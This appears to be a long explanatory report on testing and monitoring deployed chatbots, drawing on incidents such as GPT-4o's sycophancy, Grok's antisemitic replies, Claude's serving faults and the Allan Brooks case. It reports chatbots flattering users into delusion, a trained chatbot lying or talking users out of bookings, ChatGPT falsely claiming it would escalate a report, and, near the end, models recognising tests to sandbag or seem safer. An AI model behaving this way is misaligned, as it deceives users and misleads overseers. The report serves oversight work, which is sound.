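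Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this, and the model scored about the same after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before. A developer who sampled users at random would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including even one of the 2%, and a single bad conversation is easy to dismiss. Developers would do better to simulate dependent and easily influenced users deliberately and report their results separately.

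Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which improved scores on public tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

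The users were simulated and the models were fairly small, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update confirms that rewarding user approval can produce flattery in a real product, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI found that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, which is another reason to test with customer histories loaded.

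Users may also fail to notice that flattery is bad for them. The Next Web (2026) describes Stanford experiments with more than 2,400 participants. In them, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility, an effect that an immediate rating can't measure.

Rewards that developers apply in one setting can spread a habit well beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, usually in metaphors. The increase did not look alarming, but it continued in later models. OpenAI eventually found that replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other replies.

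OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for sounding nerdy, which favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also grew in replies without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's replies as training examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to use an instruction to suppress its mentions of goblins. Software can detect habits that testers wouldn't think to check for by comparing how often each word appears in the old and new versions' replies.

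### Grok repeats the tone of extremist posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had changed some of the software around Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, and the change accidentally brought back old instructions.

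To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and watched how the replies changed, a method called ablation. They blamed three passages. The first instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

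The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies. The company said it had seen the bad replies that morning. Its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), also thanked the X users who had helped identify the abuse. Afterwards xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish Grok's new instructions.

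Tay also lasted about 16 hours on the same platform, and in both cases strangers' posts influenced what a company's account published. But people probably dictated most of Tay's worst tweets, while Grok wrote its own replies to suit the thread. Grok had no single command to remove, and two of the three passages look harmless enough to pass a review. Microsoft had noticed in 2023 that Bing Chat sometimes matched the tone of a question, and doing so was part of Grok's instructions.

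xAI wrote that the fault in Grok was "independent of the underlying language model", so tests of the model alone would have given the same results before and after the update. Grok also had not learned anything from its users. To find the fault, a tester would have had to load the full live instructions and ask Grok to reply in threads that contained extremist posts. A few dozen threads might have been enough, because the fault quickly became obvious on X.

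The explanation is incomplete. Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Matching the tone of a thread does not easily explain those, though the passage about giving offence might. The statement, as Engadget quotes it, also does not mention any test that the update passed before release.

### Faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave some users worse answers, even though the company had not changed the model's parameters or instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model.

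The first problem began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Someone who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

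On 25 August a configuration error began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. That week Anthropic also changed the code that chooses each token. The code finds the most likely candidates and then draws one of them. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the candidates, but with certain batch sizes and settings this method could drop the most likely token. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

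Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer can still be right. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but their complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. The programmer Simon Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that claims of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded.

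Anthropic began investigating in late August. It fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach some platforms, and rolled back the other faults between 2 and 12 September. It then wrote tests that better distinguished working software from broken software, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live servers. A test server that receives requests directly would never have shown the routing fault. Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

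In April 2026 the company published another explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time it had made three changes to the product, each for a sensible reason.

| Change | Reason | Live in 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
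| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

Anthropic made the first change after its tests showed that it slightly lowered quality and made waits much shorter. The company thought the tradeoff was worthwhile, but its customers disagreed.

The second change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A separate change to how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

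The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of testing found no problem. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after users complained. It removed the instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop. Running the broader set first would probably have stopped the release.

Anthropic published the explanation after weeks of user backlash, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing it was constructive, but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. It also said it will run a broad set of tests for every change to the instructions and hold riskier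 changes for a "soak period" of limited use, to give slow faults time to appear.

OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind in January 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January it reduced two settings for how long GPT-5.2 reasoned and unintentionally reduced a third. It restored the third on 4 February, 25 days later. A program that compared the live settings with the intended ones could have found the error the same day.

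### A release procedure

To decide whether to release a new version of its chatbot, the ferry company can start by running the same conversations through the old and new versions, with the live instructions included. A grader then compares the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The conversations should include angry customers, customers with a year of stored notes, and customers who return to a conversation after a break. The company should also add a test for every past fault. If the update combines several changes, the final tests must cover them together.

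Before it sees any test results, the company should write down what would block a release. It might decide not to release a new version if it wrongly promises a refund in more than two of 1,000 test conversations, or if two testers independently report the same odd behaviour and nobody has explained it. The second condition is for cases like GPT-4o, where a few people's impressions were weighed against good test results. The company can often turn a vague impression into a measurement by asking the tester for 20 messages that bring out the behaviour and running them on both the old and new versions. Somebody must still be able to overrule the criteria, but should have to sign a written reason.

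A version that passes testing goes to a few customers first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a "partial and time-limited deployment of a change" and an evaluation of that change. The customers who get the new version are the canary group, and the rest are the control group. The company should assign customers at random and compare both groups over the same days. Otherwise, a storm that doubles refund requests could make a good update look bad.

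OpenAI extended its GPT-4o update to everyone within about a day, then watched the results for two more days. Holding the update at 1% of users over the weekend would have exposed at most about five million weekly users. OpenAI might still have missed the fault, because the small group in the A/B test had liked the new version.

### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose the current version wrongly promises a refund to one customer in 1,000, and the ferry company wants to know if an update doubles that rate. If it does, and each group has n customers, then on average n/1,000 customers will be affected in the control group and 2n/1,000 in the canary group, a difference of n/1,000.

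Chance alone will also produce differences. For rare events, the standard deviation of a count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about the square root of the expected count. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is therefore about √(3n/1,000). By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which limits false alarms to 5%. For an 80% chance of passing that line, the expected difference has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, or 2.8 in total:

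n/1,000 = 2.8 × √(3n/1,000)

Squaring both sides and dividing by n/1,000 gives n/1,000 = 2.8² × 3, or about 23.5. The company needs about 23,500 customers in each group, or 47,000 in total. It would expect about 24 affected customers in one group and 47 in the other.

If 2,000 people use the chatbot each day, a comparison that splits them evenly between the old and new versions would take 24 days. If only 1% of them got the new version, the comparison would take more than two years, even with everyone else as the control group. After a week, only 140 customers would have used the new version, and even if none of them had a problem, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three. The company can therefore catch a disaster at an early stage, but it has to widen the release to detect a small rise in the failure rate.

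ChatGPT does not have this difficulty. In April 2025, 0.01% of its weekly users would have been 50,000 people, enough for both groups.

The calculation assumes that the company finds out about every affected customer. If it counts complaints, and only one affected customer in ten complains, the rates it sees are one and two in 10,000, and it needs ten times as many people. Having a grader read the conversations avoids most of that increase. The company should count customers, not messages, because one customer's messages are not independent. It should also choose its main measure in advance, because with 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look bad when nothing has changed.

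The company should also decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, and practise rolling back. OpenAI reported in its release notes for June 2025 that it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. For GPT-4o, it changed the instructions as a quick, partial remedy while it prepared the slower rollback. A small company could do the same if it kept a tested set of cautious instructions ready.

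### When users miss the old version

Even an improvement can be a loss for people who are attached to a chatbot's personality. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues published in September 2026. They analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each chatbot. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced.

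The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

The researchers measured language and did not diagnose anyone. Reddit users are also likely to use chatbots more than most people, and De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly. But if a company has hundreds of millions of users, even a small share in severe distress would be many people.

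When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. Their reasons were practical as well as emotional. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and fitting it into their routines, and they objected to losing it without warning. A company could help these users by keeping the old version available for a while, whatever it thinks of emotional attachment to software.

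These reactions also make a live comparison harder to interpret. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and many disliked a model that flattered them less. If a company blocked every update that lowered satisfaction, it could never correct a chatbot that was too agreeable. A company needs to measure flattery separately and decide before the comparison how large a drop in satisfaction it will accept to reduce flattery.

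Giving users notice of a change is easier than cancelling an improvement. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and longer for later retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of research on OpenAI's user forum, also recommends a gradual "sunset mode", a readable copy of past conversations, and a review of the psychological effects before any major update. A company can't give notice when it has to withdraw a dangerous version at once, but if it finds a fault like GPT-4o's flattery early, users will have had less time to grow attached to that version.

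## Monitoring live conversations

The faults in ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all reached the public, and users' reactions helped expose each of them. Companies monitor live conversations to notice such faults sooner and to estimate their prevalence, the share of real conversations or messages in which they occur. This is difficult because the worst faults are so rare that a classifier that is right 99% of the time can still raise a hundred false alarms for every real one. A real alarm is useful only if someone with the authority to act sees it.

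### Blocking a reply or finding it later

The ferry company could have a filter scan every draft reply for other customers' booking numbers and hold back any reply that contains one, so the customer never sees the fault. But the filter has to work almost instantly, using only the conversation so far, and each false alarm deprives a customer of a good answer.

After a conversation ends, a company can review the whole transcript with a slower, better model and compare it with thousands of others. False alarms at this stage waste only staff time. This works for mistakes the company can correct the next day, such as a wrongly promised refund. But a customer who was advised to take a triple dose of seasickness tablets may already have done so, so a filter should check replies of that kind before they are sent, even if it sometimes blocks a good one.

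A company can also change how the rest of a conversation goes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now end chats fixated on violence.

### Which conversations to sample

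What a company may read depends on what its users have agreed to. BlenderBot 3 let users opt out by unticking a box. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy for Clio, a system that analyses Claude conversations in bulk. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published results only from individual users, not business customers. Anthropic's safety investigations also cover some business traffic, but they exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose agreements rule out keeping their data. If a fault appears only in those accounts, Anthropic will probably learn of it only through a complaint.

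A company needs a random sample of messages to estimate how many are harmful. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million will contain about 100 harmful ones, give or take 20, so the estimated rate could still be off by about 20%. People can't read that many messages, so software has to review most of them.

Reviewers will find more examples of a rare fault if they choose conversations where it is likely. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so. Before the 2024 US elections, it selected conversations about politics and voting. The ferry company could examine every conversation that mentions a refund, but it should not mix these with its random sample when calculating a rate.

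### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.9% of the 10,094 flagged messages would be harmful. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

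A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower model rereads every flagged message and confirms 90% of the real alarms. How much this helps depends on how many false alarms it also confirms.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Second check confirms 1% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% | 14 |
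| Second check confirms 30% of false alarms | 86 | 3,000 | 2.8% | 14 |

At two minutes per alarm, people would need about 336 hours to review all the classifier's alarms. They would need only about six hours to review those the second check confirmed, if it confirmed 1% of the false ones. There is a real risk that it would confirm 30% instead, because messages that one model misclassifies often mislead another. For example, both may flag a novelist's murder scene as a threat. The second check also rejects nine real cases, so a company should still have reviewers read a few of the rejected messages.

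A company can also raise the score at which the classifier flags a message. If a million messages included 100 harmful ones, a higher threshold might catch 70% of those and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. About 6.5% of the flagged messages would then be harmful, but the classifier would miss 30 harmful messages.

For faults that build up slowly, counting alarms across a conversation works better than judging each alarm separately. With a false alarm rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 200 messages would produce about two alarms. Twenty would be extremely unlikely if false alarms were independent. They often aren't, since a novelist who writes about murder in every message may trigger many of them, but a conversation with 20 alarms still deserves a reviewer's attention much more than one with a single alarm.

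### Grouping similar conversations

Clio is meant to reveal patterns that nobody has named in advance, whereas a classifier finds only what its developers thought to look for. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example as a request for help with a job application. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The standard k-means algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings, which an analyst can browse without reading any conversation.

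Clio protects privacy at four points:

- The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
- The software discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that describes a cluster also has instructions to leave out private details.
- Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

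Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which the ferry company could afford. The company might learn from the clusters, for instance, that hundreds of customers were asking about a student discount the chatbot had made up.

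The system found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, which Anthropic then removed.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain many personal details. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These comparisons treat the model's ratings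 as correct, but in some cases the model may have been wrong instead of the classifiers.

Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it for safety. Anthropic then keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see those results. Weaker protections are hard to avoid if the purpose is to find and stop particular abusers, but a user who has heard only that Clio hides individuals would misunderstand how it is used.

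Even the full protections do not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries. For example, a minimum cluster size would protect a person less if an attacker could open dozens of accounts to fill the cluster with similar conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Before Anthropic punishes an account because of a cluster, members of its safety team investigate.

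### Human reviewers and users' reports

Reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they make mistakes too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a lawsuit about a ChatGPT user who was allegedly stalking people. According to the suit, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it, but a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored the account. These are allegations, but reviewers could plausibly make such an error, because they get used to dismissing alarms if 99 in 100 are false. Companies can check for this by slipping known bad cases into the queue, as testers do with graders.

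Users' own reports contain fewer false alarms but miss most faults, as BlenderBot 3's rating buttons showed. They can still give the earliest warning of a new problem. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble was a wave of puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. A classifier for insults or dangerous requests would not have flagged those conversations, because the users were delighted.

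### Setting an alarm and deciding who may act

Even a good chatbot makes some mistakes every day, so a company has to decide how many should set off an alarm. Suppose graders find an average of four wrongly promised refunds a day in the ferry company's conversations. If the company sets the alarm at ten, chance alone will trigger it on about 0.8% of days, or three times a year. A lower threshold would catch real faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

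The company should also decide in advance who may respond, because the person on duty at midnight may not know whether they are allowed to switch anything off. It could write down rules like these:

| What monitoring finds | Who decides | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's booking number in a draft reply | The filter | Block the reply |
| One wrongly promised refund | Customer service | Write to the customer |
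| Ten wrongly promised refunds in a day | The engineer on duty | Roll back without asking permission |
| A customer who threatens to hurt someone | A trained reviewer and a named manager | Call the police |

### What OpenAI has measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment. The last column multiplies those percentages by 800 million, the number of weekly users at the time according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

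| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The two suicide percentages also measure slightly different things, because the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

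These estimates are very sensitive to false alarms. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of the remaining messages would double the estimate, and one that wrongly flags 1% would make it about a hundred times too high. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

The estimates may also be too low. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that psychosis and mania are at least ten times as common in the general population, and that about 5% of people have suicidal thoughts each year. A yearly rate should be higher than a weekly one, and many people never mention such thoughts to a chatbot. The figures are therefore best read as estimates of how many people show recognisable signs in a week of conversations, rather than how many are ill.

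They also don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly or caused the problem. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced undesirable replies in live mental health conversations by 65 to 80%, but it did not give the rates before and after. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both reductions of 70%, but the first leaves ten times as many bad replies. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for judging them is uncertain.

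In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new prevalence estimates. Rijo reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether that is many or few without the number of accounts that reviewers considered, or figures for earlier quarters. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

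### Allan Brooks and the unused alarm

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he talked with it for about 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. According to the complaint in his lawsuit, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He stopped believing in the discovery after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to 0%.

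Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts, which run to over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. The complaint reproduces his results for one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The tools flagged 83.2% of them for validating Brooks too much, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that he was unique.

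Adler ran the tools months later, so his results don't show whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations in May. He chose one conversation from a much longer record, and the rates varied between conversations. The percentages would also be more informative alongside the rate for ordinary chats, because ChatGPT was flattering many people that spring. Stanford researchers examined 391,562 messages from people with delusional conversations and found sycophancy in over 70% of the chatbots' messages. Even if the tools flagged half of all ordinary replies, a conversation in which they flagged over 80% for weeks would have stood out.

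*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". A classifier only produces a score, so to protect Brooks, OpenAI would have had to run it while he was chatting, combine the scores over many messages, and respond to a high total, for example by switching to a different model or suggesting a new chat.

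Brooks's own reports did not help either. When he wrote that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later that people would review it as a serious incident. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to escalate a conversation. Such replies could have delayed a real report from someone less persistent. Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and then sent general advice about errors. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

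Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe them honestly. The ferry company could add a regression test in which a customer asks the chatbot to report a problem to the manager. The chatbot should pass only if it gives the complaints address or actually sends the report.

### From detection to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended the account, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. In a column for the news site iNews24, the South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) separates what both sides accept from what the courts have yet to decide. OpenAI admits that it suspended the account without notifying the police, and its chief executive has apologised for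 not notifying them. The company says that the conversations met its standard for a suspension but not its higher standard for a police report. Victims' lawyers say that the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives overruled it. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved.

OpenAI had told the public in 2025 that reviewers could report users who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. "Imminent" is a high standard, and the attack came eight months after the suspension. A lower standard would probably catch more real threats but would also send the police to more people who are writing fiction or venting anger. If one in 1,000 suspended users would go on to attack someone, reporting all of them would lead to 999 unnecessary police inquiries for each useful one, some of them dangerous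 for the user.

Jung argues that companies should set a procedure for handling threats before they need it. They should write down how specific and imminent a threat must be, whether it must name a target, and who decides, and they should keep a record of each decision that nobody can alter. Such a procedure would have shown who assessed the threat in the Tumbler Ridge case and by what standard, though it would not have guaranteed a call to the police.

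### Detecting gradual change

A daily alarm is slow to catch small changes. If the ferry chatbot's wrong refunds rose from four a day to six, an alarm set at ten would take about 12 days to go off on average. A method called a cumulative sum catches small changes better. Each day the company subtracts five from the number of wrong refunds and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. While the rate stays at four, the total keeps falling back towards zero. But after days with 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7 wrong refunds, it reaches nine. If the company has set the alarm to go off at a limit of eight, it goes off on the sixth day, although no single day would have set off the daily alarm. The company can choose the limit by checking how often the total would have crossed it during a past period when the chatbot was working well.

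An alarm doesn't show whether the chatbot or its users changed. Suppose the chatbot wrongly promises refunds to 1% of angry customers and 0.1% of calm ones. If 10% of customers are angry, the overall rate is 0.19%. After a storm, 40% might be angry, and the rate would rise to 0.46% even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Comparing the rate among angry customers before and after the storm would show that it had stayed at 1%.

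The company should also send the live chatbot the same set of test conversations every day. If the failure rate rises on these conversations too, the cause is probably the chatbot or the grader. Staff can check the grader by having it judge a fixed set of old transcripts again and seeing whether its verdicts have changed. OpenAI warns that its future mental health figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. OpenAI could make the figures comparable by applying the old and new methods to the same sample for a while.

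Change can also happen across one person's conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes someone who shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and makes a seemingly harmless request in another. A monitor that reads each chat separately would miss the connection. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rates here either. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, which could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent user as a risk.

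### Privacy

Every improvement in monitoring described so far involves reading more of users' conversations, keeping them longer or linking them to a person. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages. Some, including people in distress whom the monitoring is meant to help, will stop if they think a stranger may read what they write. In Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them*, researchers propose filters that flag harmful conversations but acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

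Stored conversations can also end up with governments. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI had received 75 in the previous six months and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. These are few requests for a service with 900 million users, but a company can't hand over what it has deleted. The ferry company could keep full transcripts for a month, then keep only the counts and the confirmed faults with names removed. A month is a compromise, because after that the company could no longer search old conversations for a fault it discovers later.

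### What the law requires

No single law tells companies how to monitor a chatbot. Most existing duties cover a particular harm or a particular kind of developer.

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report known child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

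As enacted, California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. The law took effect in January 2026, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how many referrals they made. It exempts bots that only do customer service, so it would not apply to the ferry company.

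Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's health, and report them without undue delay. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to report incidents, normally within 15 days, but its definition is aimed at catastrophes such as losing control of a model, so a case like Brooks's would probably not qualify.

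Courts may create broader duties. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026 over Tumbler Ridge, seeking its costs and an order to change how the company handles violent conversations. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), the case depends on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has instead sued OpenAI under the state's general law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

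Jung points out that under South Korean law a company could face legal trouble whether or not it reports planned violence. No statute requires a private platform to report it, but a company that stays silent may face a negligence claim, and one that reports may have to prove that the danger was urgent enough to justify disclosing personal data. He also notes that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looked. If courts punish only companies that detected a threat and misjudged it, the easiest way to avoid liability will be to monitor less. A duty to monitor for a few defined dangers, with some protection for decisions made in good faith, would avoid creating that incentive.

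## Predicting live behaviour by replaying real conversations, 2026

Monitoring measures a fault only after users have encountered it. In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a way to estimate before release how often faults will occur. Developers take real conversations with the current chatbot, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and count the faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. It predicted well whether a fault would become much more or less common. For the newest model, however, its estimates of fault rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would not change.

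### Why hard tests are a poor guide to live rates

Developers usually choose test prompts that are likely to make a model fail. One of OpenAI's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the set's harassment prompts, but only about 0.063% of its live replies contained harassment. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but developers cannot calculate the live rate from the test rate.

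Hard prompts can also miss changes between models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both passed every extremism prompt, yet the rate of extremist content in live replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead testers. A model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or it may seem safer and more cooperative than it is.

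Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate run of the model a transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning one that checks whether it acts as its developers intend. The third measure was a search for any reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

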